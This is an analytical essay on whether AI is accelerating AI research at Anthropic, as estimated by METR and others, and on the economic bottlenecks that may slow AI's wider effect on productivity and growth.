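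The main difficulty is noise, because a laboratory has far fewer research teams than METR had programming tasks, and a team may work for weeks on an idea that fails. Teams also share what they learn, so a discovery made with the new model would soon help those using the old one. The laboratory could limit this sharing by giving teams separate problems and keeping results private until the trial ends. It could also repeat the trial with each new model, choosing by lottery which teams get access first, and combine the results.

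## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

If AI makes individual researchers two or three times as productive, the models they build should be improving faster than before. Checking this means judging both whether the rate of progress has changed and what changed it. Suppose a laboratory's best score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30. AI assistance could have caused the doubling, but so could a hiring spree, a much bigger training run or a lucky discovery.

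### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on both points is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

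METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

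### How firm the doubling is

A confidence interval does not include uncertainty about the method itself. When METR changed the method, for example by using different benchmarks or leaving out certain models, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version still gave an estimate near two. The most important exception, the analysis that included other developers' models, gave 1.4.

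METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was improving, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first is right, and Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was, for example, 20 points a year instead of 15, then its later rate of 29 points a year is 1.45 times as fast rather than about 1.9 times. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

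The philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

This could happen even if training compute grew at a steady average rate. For example, a hypothetical company whose compute grows fourfold a year could train models of the same size for 18 months and then train one eight times as large. If each tenfold increase in compute added 15 points, the large model would gain about 13.5 points at once. A trend line drawn through the earlier models would be too flat, and one that included the new model would be too steep.

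dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if the slope after it is also 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's assessment argues against a jump with no change in slope. Later models should help to decide between these readings, because a year of progress would add about 15 points at the old rate, 21 at 1.4 times that rate and 29 at 1.9 times.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores are only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for its conclusion. This is a fair description of METR's reasoning, but it can't persuade anyone who has not seen the redacted part. Public data allow a partial check. According to Rodriguez, Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who modelled the automation of research tasks, examined these data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

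The kind of task matters too. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explains that "well-specified" tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. Messier work may not have sped up as much. But the index can also understate progress. METR points out that AI's mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

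### Released and unreleased models

Progress in released models has accelerated much less. On Epoch AI's index, the top score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, only slightly above the trend of 14 to 15 points that Epoch has measured since 2024.

However, Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the top score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. This earlier acceleration began ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so progress has already nearly doubled its pace once without coding agents. Almost all of METR's baseline, which starts in March 2024, falls within the faster period.

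Kinniment, Shetty and other METR researchers tested released models separately. Their 2026 paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Capabilities can improve rapidly at a constant rate, so rapid improvement doesn't settle whether progress has accelerated.

An industry's total growth can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic came to make up more of the revenue. The top score on a capability index could likewise start rising faster if a fast-improving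 company overtook a slower leader. METR's study of a single company avoids this problem, but it can't show that the whole industry has accelerated.

METR could also include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of about 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

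The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public record alone could support a single step up at Mythos and no other change in pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend, but there are few of them, and some add little evidence. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

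Delays before release can hide an acceleration if they grow longer. A constant two-month delay makes the public trend two months late but leaves it just as steep. If the delay grows from one month to four over a year, outsiders see 12 months of progress spread over 15, so the pace looks a fifth slower than it is. Anthropic has delayed at least one important release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a statement by Dario Amodei that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026.

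The internal trend is the better measure for judging the feedback loop, because a laboratory's researchers can use a new model before its customers do. But outsiders have to rely on scores from models they can't test.

### Slower progress on real research tasks

Ramez Naam doubts that the loop is close to sustaining itself and thinks the usual graphs measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares benchmark-based forecasts with records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that the tasks AI can reliably do there are much shorter. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

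OpenAI published an update on its research agents in November. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, the success rate was 10 or 11 points lower on the longer tasks. If each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by about that much, the gain since March equals roughly two doublings in seven months, slightly faster than the four-month doubling that Anthropic reports for METR's time horizon.

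The same rule of thumb suggests that in October the agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 15 to 30 minutes. This estimate is a crude extrapolation from two groups of tasks, and success also depends on the kind of work. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Still, the estimate shows how agents can be improving fast and remain unreliable on long tasks.

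Naam's evidence is less useful for deciding whether progress has sped up. His measurements from March and October can show that agents improved, but showing that the rate of improvement changed requires measurements from at least three dates. His measurements also come from OpenAI, while METR's doubling is a finding about Anthropic.

### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute still contributes a great deal to progress, but its contribution has stayed roughly constant.

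Across the industry, fourfold yearly growth in training compute adds about 9 points a year on Epoch's index. If the same holds for Anthropic's index, better algorithms, data and training methods contributed about 6 of the old 15 points. They would now have to contribute 20 of the 29, which means their contribution would have more than tripled while overall progress doubled. METR considered a clear acceleration surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast.

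METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 11 of the extra 14 points a year, and other causes account for 3. The estimate also implies that Anthropic would be gaining about 18 points a year without AI. The part of progress that does not come from compute would be 20 points a year instead of 9, or about 2.2 times as fast as without AI.

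Kwa's productivity estimate for Anthropic's researchers implies a smaller effect, with AI making research 1.4 to 1.65 times as fast. His estimate covers the second quarter of 2026, and later models may help more. The acceleration may also be less than 1.9 times, or AI's share of it less than 80 per cent. The productivity evidence supports a substantial contribution from AI, but gives weaker support for one as large as those two figures imply.

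The timing fits METR's explanation only in part. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration seems to start in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic was fairly confident that AI did not cause its 2025 speed-up. On this account, something else started the acceleration and AI has kept it going. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it has lasted.

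Staff also told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One said people found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what worked. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR calls the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual gain doesn't equal a gain for the company. If labour's weight in research is between one-third and 0.55, a true twelvefold uplift would make research 2.3 to 3.9 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's conclusion, but they leave so much room for exaggeration that they would also fit many other conclusions.

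Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

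Bot Mutiny lists other reasons for caution. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. METR disclosed all of this itself, which is some reason to trust its account.

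Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

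### Anthropic's estimates of its own pace

Anthropic has had to judge its own acceleration because its safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" two years of baseline progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and even faster progress likely to follow. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would usually have a smaller effect on the pace of progress.

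METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning twice. In its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found the report's own evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

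In August, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but thought the public report understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.

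| Source, 2026 | Pace compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private risk report | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 times on the AECI, about 2 times overall |

The figures don't establish a trend, because they come from different methods and models, and the figure for Opus 5.5 is only a minimum. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so its data can't distinguish a company just below the threshold of 2 from one well above it.

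In documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

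A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner argues that the two statements are compatible, since the card assesses one model and the filing assesses where the company's research is going. A company that acts on expectations can act sooner than one that waits for proof, because a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the research that caused it. But the evidence behind the determination is even harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other things, from METR's assessment.

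### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

A loop strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace of progress, so a doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the loop strength. Once growth has settled at a steady rate, the loop strength equals the share of progress that the loop supplies. If AI supplies 11 of the 20 points that do not come from training compute, the loop strength is 0.55. If growth in compute also makes AI more useful for research, the 11 points should be divided by all 29, which gives about 0.4. Both values are close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from earlier data, though all three rest on uncertain inputs.

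This method can't detect a loop strength above 1, because AI's share of progress can't exceed 100%. In a loop that strong, growth would never settle at a constant rate. AI's share would start small and keep rising, so an early measurement could look the same as one from a weaker loop that was levelling off. Useful evidence of the stronger loop would be a pace of progress that kept rising while growth in staff and compute did not. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently. But with so few models since October 2025, it is hard to tell a constant rate of 1.9 from one that has climbed from, say, 1.4 to 2.4.

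METR also found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would take effect within 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view changed several times during the assessment. The finding also applies only to a company that keeps getting more chips.

AI hasn't replaced the people doing the research either. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In an essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

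Amodei also announced changes that will make the next year of data harder to interpret. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. If the scores of Anthropic's models rise more slowly in 2027, forecasters will have to work out how much of the slowdown was deliberate before concluding that the feedback loop between AI and AI research has weakened.

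## Bottlenecks in firms that use AI

AI models can improve twice as fast without making the economy grow any faster. Other companies have to turn the models into goods and services that people pay for, and many economists who forecast modest growth expect that step to be slow. They can accept METR's finding about Anthropic and still predict that most firms will see little effect for years.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

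Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities from broad, economically useful ones, and the research feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. A model that gets better at optimising training code helps to build its successor even if it gets no better at running a hotel.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency improves them. In an invented example, three successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 9 and 7 months, so AI research is speeding up. But the doublings raise broad capability by 10, 6 and 3 per cent, so its growth slows from about 0.8 per cent a month to 0.7 and then 0.4. Its growth would speed up only if the time per doubling fell by a larger proportion than the capability gain per doubling.

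The pass-through might well shrink. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so ordinary scaling could make AI better than human researchers at such tasks while a lack of data holds it back in practical work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they also describe how a narrow one could lead to a broad one. A system built to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning on the job, which would help with almost any kind of work. Nobody has good evidence on how likely this is.

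### Weak links

AI that can do many tasks may still add little to output if it can't do an essential one. Economists call such essential tasks or components *weak links*. For example, the failure of one seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the US economy as a chain of this kind. People or machines can do each task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. The answer is

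> new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to software, to half of all paid labour (their stand-in for cognitive work) and to everything except a last 5 per cent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Software, 2% of GDP | Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 95% of GDP |
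|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. At that value, making all of a country's cognitive work free would give it a one-time increase in output of about a fifth. At 0.75, its output would more than triple. The argument therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for an economy run mostly by machines.

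The history of computing gives the argument some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that people now have on their desks about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. Jones's slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), add that computers' share of the economy has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 per cent since the 1980s. Companies use far more computing now, but its price has fallen so fast that its share of their spending has not grown.

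These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its old trend, or 15 per cent in Jones's later slides. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In this model, weak links delay an explosion but don't rule it out. Jones expects that, over about 30 years, AI will change the world much more than the internet did.

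The historical pace of automation is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". The estimates imply that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

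Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that raises productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding them back. Coey also suggests adding a stock of "digital workers" that grows with investment in AI. This changes the model less than it seems, because machines in it can already replace people at any task they do more cheaply. The disagreement is about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

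### One slow step in an insurance claim

Suppose an insurer needs ten hours of staff time to settle a claim for a damaged roof. Clerks spend eight hours checking the policy, estimating the cost and writing letters, and an inspector spends two hours visiting the house. AI then cuts the clerks' time to six minutes. The claim now takes 2.1 hours of work, so the process looks almost five times as productive.

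The insurer has 80 clerks and 20 inspectors, who each work 40 hours a week. Before AI, the clerks could process 400 claims a week and the inspectors could visit 400 houses. With AI, the clerks could process 32,000 claims a week, but the inspectors can still visit only 400 houses, so the insurer still settles 400 claims a week.

The effect on employment and productivity then depends on the insurer's managers. They could dismiss nearly all the clerks, which would raise output per employee almost fivefold without changing total output. They could instead retrain clerks as inspectors and eventually settle about 1,900 claims a week, but the number of damaged roofs wouldn't rise, so they would have to win customers from other insurers. If they did neither for a year, they could truthfully report in a survey that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity.

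The example also shows why Coey expects innovation to move to the bottleneck. Letting customers film their own roofs might halve the inspector's time. Before AI, that would have saved one hour out of ten. Now it would save one hour out of 2.1, almost half of the remaining work, so the insurer has a much stronger reason to try it. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since the 2005 DARPA competition for driverless vehicles, even though the rewards for replacing drivers are enormous.

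People who do the remaining step may also become more valuable. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the other tasks in their job, which software has not taken over.

### Baumol's cost disease

Industries whose productivity grows slowest also come to take up more of the economy's spending, as the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages, and hospitals and schools have to raise theirs to keep their staff. If a nurse can care for no more patients than before, each patient's care costs more. People still want health care and education, so they spend a growing share of their money on them.

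A country's productivity growth is roughly the average of productivity growth in its industries, weighted by spending. Suppose productivity grows by 20 per cent a year in industries that AI transforms and by 1 per cent in the others. When each group accounts for half of spending, the average is 10.5 per cent. If the transformed industries' products become so cheap that they account for only a tenth of spending, the average falls to 2.9 per cent, even though productivity in those industries still grows by 20 per cent a year.

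The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy with two industries, one that writes opinion pieces and one that constructs buildings. If AI speeds up the writing a hundredfold but not the construction, the economy may only double in size. The essay also cites work by Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, who found that uneven innovation has slowed productivity growth in the United States.

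A product can take a larger share of spending as it gets cheaper. If the price of legal advice fell by half and people bought three times as much of it, they would spend 50 per cent more on it. Baumol's effect also requires the slow industries to stay slow. Health care accounts for about 18 per cent of US GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), so it matters a great deal whether AI can take over some of a hospital's nursing as well as its paperwork.

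### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 Acemoglu turned these doubts into a number. He used Hulten's theorem, a result in economics by which a small improvement raises total productivity by roughly

> share of GDP affected × average saving in cost

Acemoglu used estimates from earlier studies that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of the economy. Experiments with AI assistants suggested an average saving of about 27 per cent in labour costs, or 14 per cent in total costs. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14 per cent gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.66 per cent over the decade.

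Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to below 0.53 per cent because some of these tasks are "hard". Success at a hard task, such as diagnosing a cough, depends on context and is difficult to verify, so AI has less to learn from. Lichtenberg reported a figure of about 0.55 per cent, which comes from an earlier draft in which the estimate before this adjustment was 0.71 per cent.

The formula can also give a large answer. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points *a year*, about ten times as much. The economist Anton Korinek rejects the division into easy and hard tasks. According to AI Frontiers, he thinks difficulty is a matter of degree and that AI will keep taking on harder tasks as it improves. On that view, 4.6 per cent is the share that was worth automating with the AI of 2024, and it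 should grow throughout the decade.

The result also depends on how one measures the saving. If AI helped programmers to write 2.8 times as much code, but the software industry released only 30 per cent more programs and customers downloaded no more than before, the saving would be large measured by code written, much smaller by programs released, and zero by downloads.

Acemoglu's formula gives very different answers depending on which of these invented figures is used. If the same staff produce 30 per cent more releases, each release costs 23 per cent less. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so the economy gains about 0.46 per cent, two-thirds of what Acemoglu expected from all industries in ten years. Using lines of code instead would give a gain of 1.3 per cent, twice his forecast, while using downloads would give almost none. Releases seem the fairest of these measures, although a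 release has little value if nobody downloads it.

If savings in software were 23 per cent, Acemoglu's assumption of 14 per cent would be too low for that industry. National statistics are not yet enough to test the forecast as a whole, because a gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years would be only about 0.13 per cent after two, far too small to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations.

### Costs that come before the gains

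A company may have to change a great deal before a new technology makes it more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. It applies to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use but only after reorganising their work.

Suppose a company with 100 employees takes ten of them off their usual jobs for two years to clean up its data, redesign procedures and train colleagues. It pays the same wages and sells less, so its measured productivity falls by about 10 per cent. The ten employees' work is valuable, but statistics mostly don't count better procedures as output. When the new procedures come into use, productivity rises above its old level, so its path on a graph looks like a J.

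Earlier technologies took a long time to raise productivity. AI Frontiers puts the delay at about 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers. Studies found that computer investments from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when combined with new skills, reorganised work and decentralised decisions.

Firms might need less preparation to use AI than they did to use computers. An agent that can read a company's documents, use its existing software and answer messages could join a team much as a new remote employee does. It could also do some of the preparation itself, such as cleaning up data or rewriting old programs. But a new employee also learns things nobody has written down, such as which customer always pays late, and an agent would need some way to learn them too.

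People can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result, because a company that is investing wisely and one that is wasting its money both look unproductive at first. To tell them apart, economists need to follow companies long enough to see whether the gains arrive.

### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company for 28 months. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, and chose to measure productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. The company didn't limit how much AI its engineers could use, so He, Agarwal and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound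 than to an average.

Little changed when the order went out, but the company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept growing with experience, doubling only after about nine months of use. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting old work into smaller pieces.

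He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. This removes permanent differences between developers, but they chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. With stricter controls for the calendar month, the increase was 1.5-fold.

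Reviewing became the slow step, with each reviewer handling about twice as many pull requests. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. Within months of the order, automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were. The share of changes that engineers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat, so the company apparently avoided an immediate loss of quality. But those measures would not show whether engineers still understood their program well enough to change it in two years.

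Unlike the inspector's visit, human code review is a bottleneck that a company can remove by deciding to trust the machine. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other companies insist that a person must remain accountable for every change. Where people still review everything, the gains from AI can be lost while changes wait for review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a software vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests but completed only 21 per cent more tasks, and reviews took 91 per cent longer. These teams may have differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

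The gains at He and colleagues' company were largest in code projects started since 2022 and barely visible in older ones. This fits the J-curve, because old programs need the most reorganisation. It also supports the reply that new firms can replace slow ones. If start-ups built around AI were twice as productive as established companies and took 5 per cent of an industry's jobs each year, the industry's average productivity would rise by 5 per cent in the first year even if no established company changed.

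### What executives report

Broader surveys find much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 per cent of their firms used AI. But 89 per cent of the executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said it had not affected employment.

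"No effect" here probably means no effect big enough to notice. If AI makes a tenth of a firm's staff 10 per cent more productive, the firm's overall productivity rises by about 1 per cent, which an executive could easily miss among changes in prices and demand. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Companies also lacked capable agents for most of the three years, so the survey is better evidence about chatbots than about the systems of late 2026.

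The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25 per cent. These forecasts are for sales per employee, which isn't quite what Acemoglu estimated, but they are two to three times his ten-year figure and cover less than a third of the time. On average, the executives expected output to rise by 0.8 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent. They were therefore planning to take about half of the gain by employing fewer people, like the insurer that dismisses its clerks. Their employees instead expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

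Yotzov and colleagues note that their sample leaves out firms that do not exist yet. Since 2021, Americans have started businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic, and the rate has risen further since early 2025. AI may have contributed to the recent rise, but the boom began before current AI systems existed.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share rose from 5 per cent of businesses in February 2024 to 18 per cent in December 2025, an average of about 0.6 percentage points a month. It was expected to reach 21 per cent over the following six months. The gap between these figures and Yotzov and colleagues' 69 per cent comes partly from the wording of the questions and partly from who answers. The headline Census figure gives a family plumbing business the same weight as a supermarket chain, and large firms are more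 likely to use AI. These differences make the trend within one survey more informative than a comparison between two.

Many firms use AI but report little effect, which fits the J-curve, since firms that adopted AI recently are still paying for the preparation. The same pattern would appear if AI didn't work very well. Profits would not settle the question, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers. If every insurer settles claims for a fifth of the old cost, premiums may fall and profits stay the same.

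### What AI companies' revenue shows

The revenue of leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Anthropic's has grown much faster. Firms that use AI would presumably stop paying for it if it did nothing for them. Revenue is harder to dismiss than survey answers because it shows that businesses and consumers think AI is worth paying for.

The growth in AI revenue is consistent with the surveys because revenue started so low. Suppose AI companies sold $100 billion of services a year, all in the United States. That would be about 0.3 per cent of US GDP. Even if customers gained $3 for every $1 they spent, the total benefit would be about 1 per cent of GDP. If most of that went to software companies, nine in ten executives could truthfully report that they had seen no benefit.

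This explanation would soon become implausible if revenue kept tripling. After two more years the same companies would be selling $900 billion of services, or about 3 per cent of GDP. Firms could hardly spend that much without noticing a benefit or cutting back. A forecaster can therefore watch whether executives begin to report gains before revenue growth slows.

Revenue measures what customers pay, which can be more or less than what they gain. A company that wastes $1 million on AI adds as much to AI revenue as one that spends $1 million and saves $10 million. For consumers, revenue probably understates the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Brynjolfsson and others asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn, and GDP leaves out most of that gain.

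Revenue also matters more than GDP for the second, slower feedback loop, in which AI companies' income pays for more chips. This loop can run even if national output has hardly changed, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop is already running. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would weaken the loop only if it limited AI companies' sales or discouraged the investors who still finance most of their spending.

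## Limits set by government, chips and power

A company that has reorganised itself around AI may still have to wait for people outside it. A drugmaker can't sell a medicine until a regulator approves it, and an AI developer can't switch on new chips until somebody supplies the electricity. The economist Tyler Cowen expects such delays to keep economic growth modest however capable AI becomes.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

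Cowen is optimistic about the technology, but in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) he expects the institutions and resources AI depends on to limit how quickly it has an effect. If AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the number of new medicines would still depend on how quickly the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them. Much of the economy consists of inefficient industries that government runs or subsidises, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI slowly. Through Baumol's cost disease, these industries also take a growing share of spending as AI makes other things cheaper. In remarks to *The Economist*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he also mentions energy, data, "human stupidity" and "institutional sluggishness" as bottlenecks.

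Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly growth. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he still thought so in June 2026, when he expected growth of about 2.5 per cent instead of 2. After ten years, that would make the economy about 5 per cent larger than it would otherwise be, compared with the gain of 1 to 1.5 per cent that Acemoglu expects. After 30 years, it would be 16 per cent larger.

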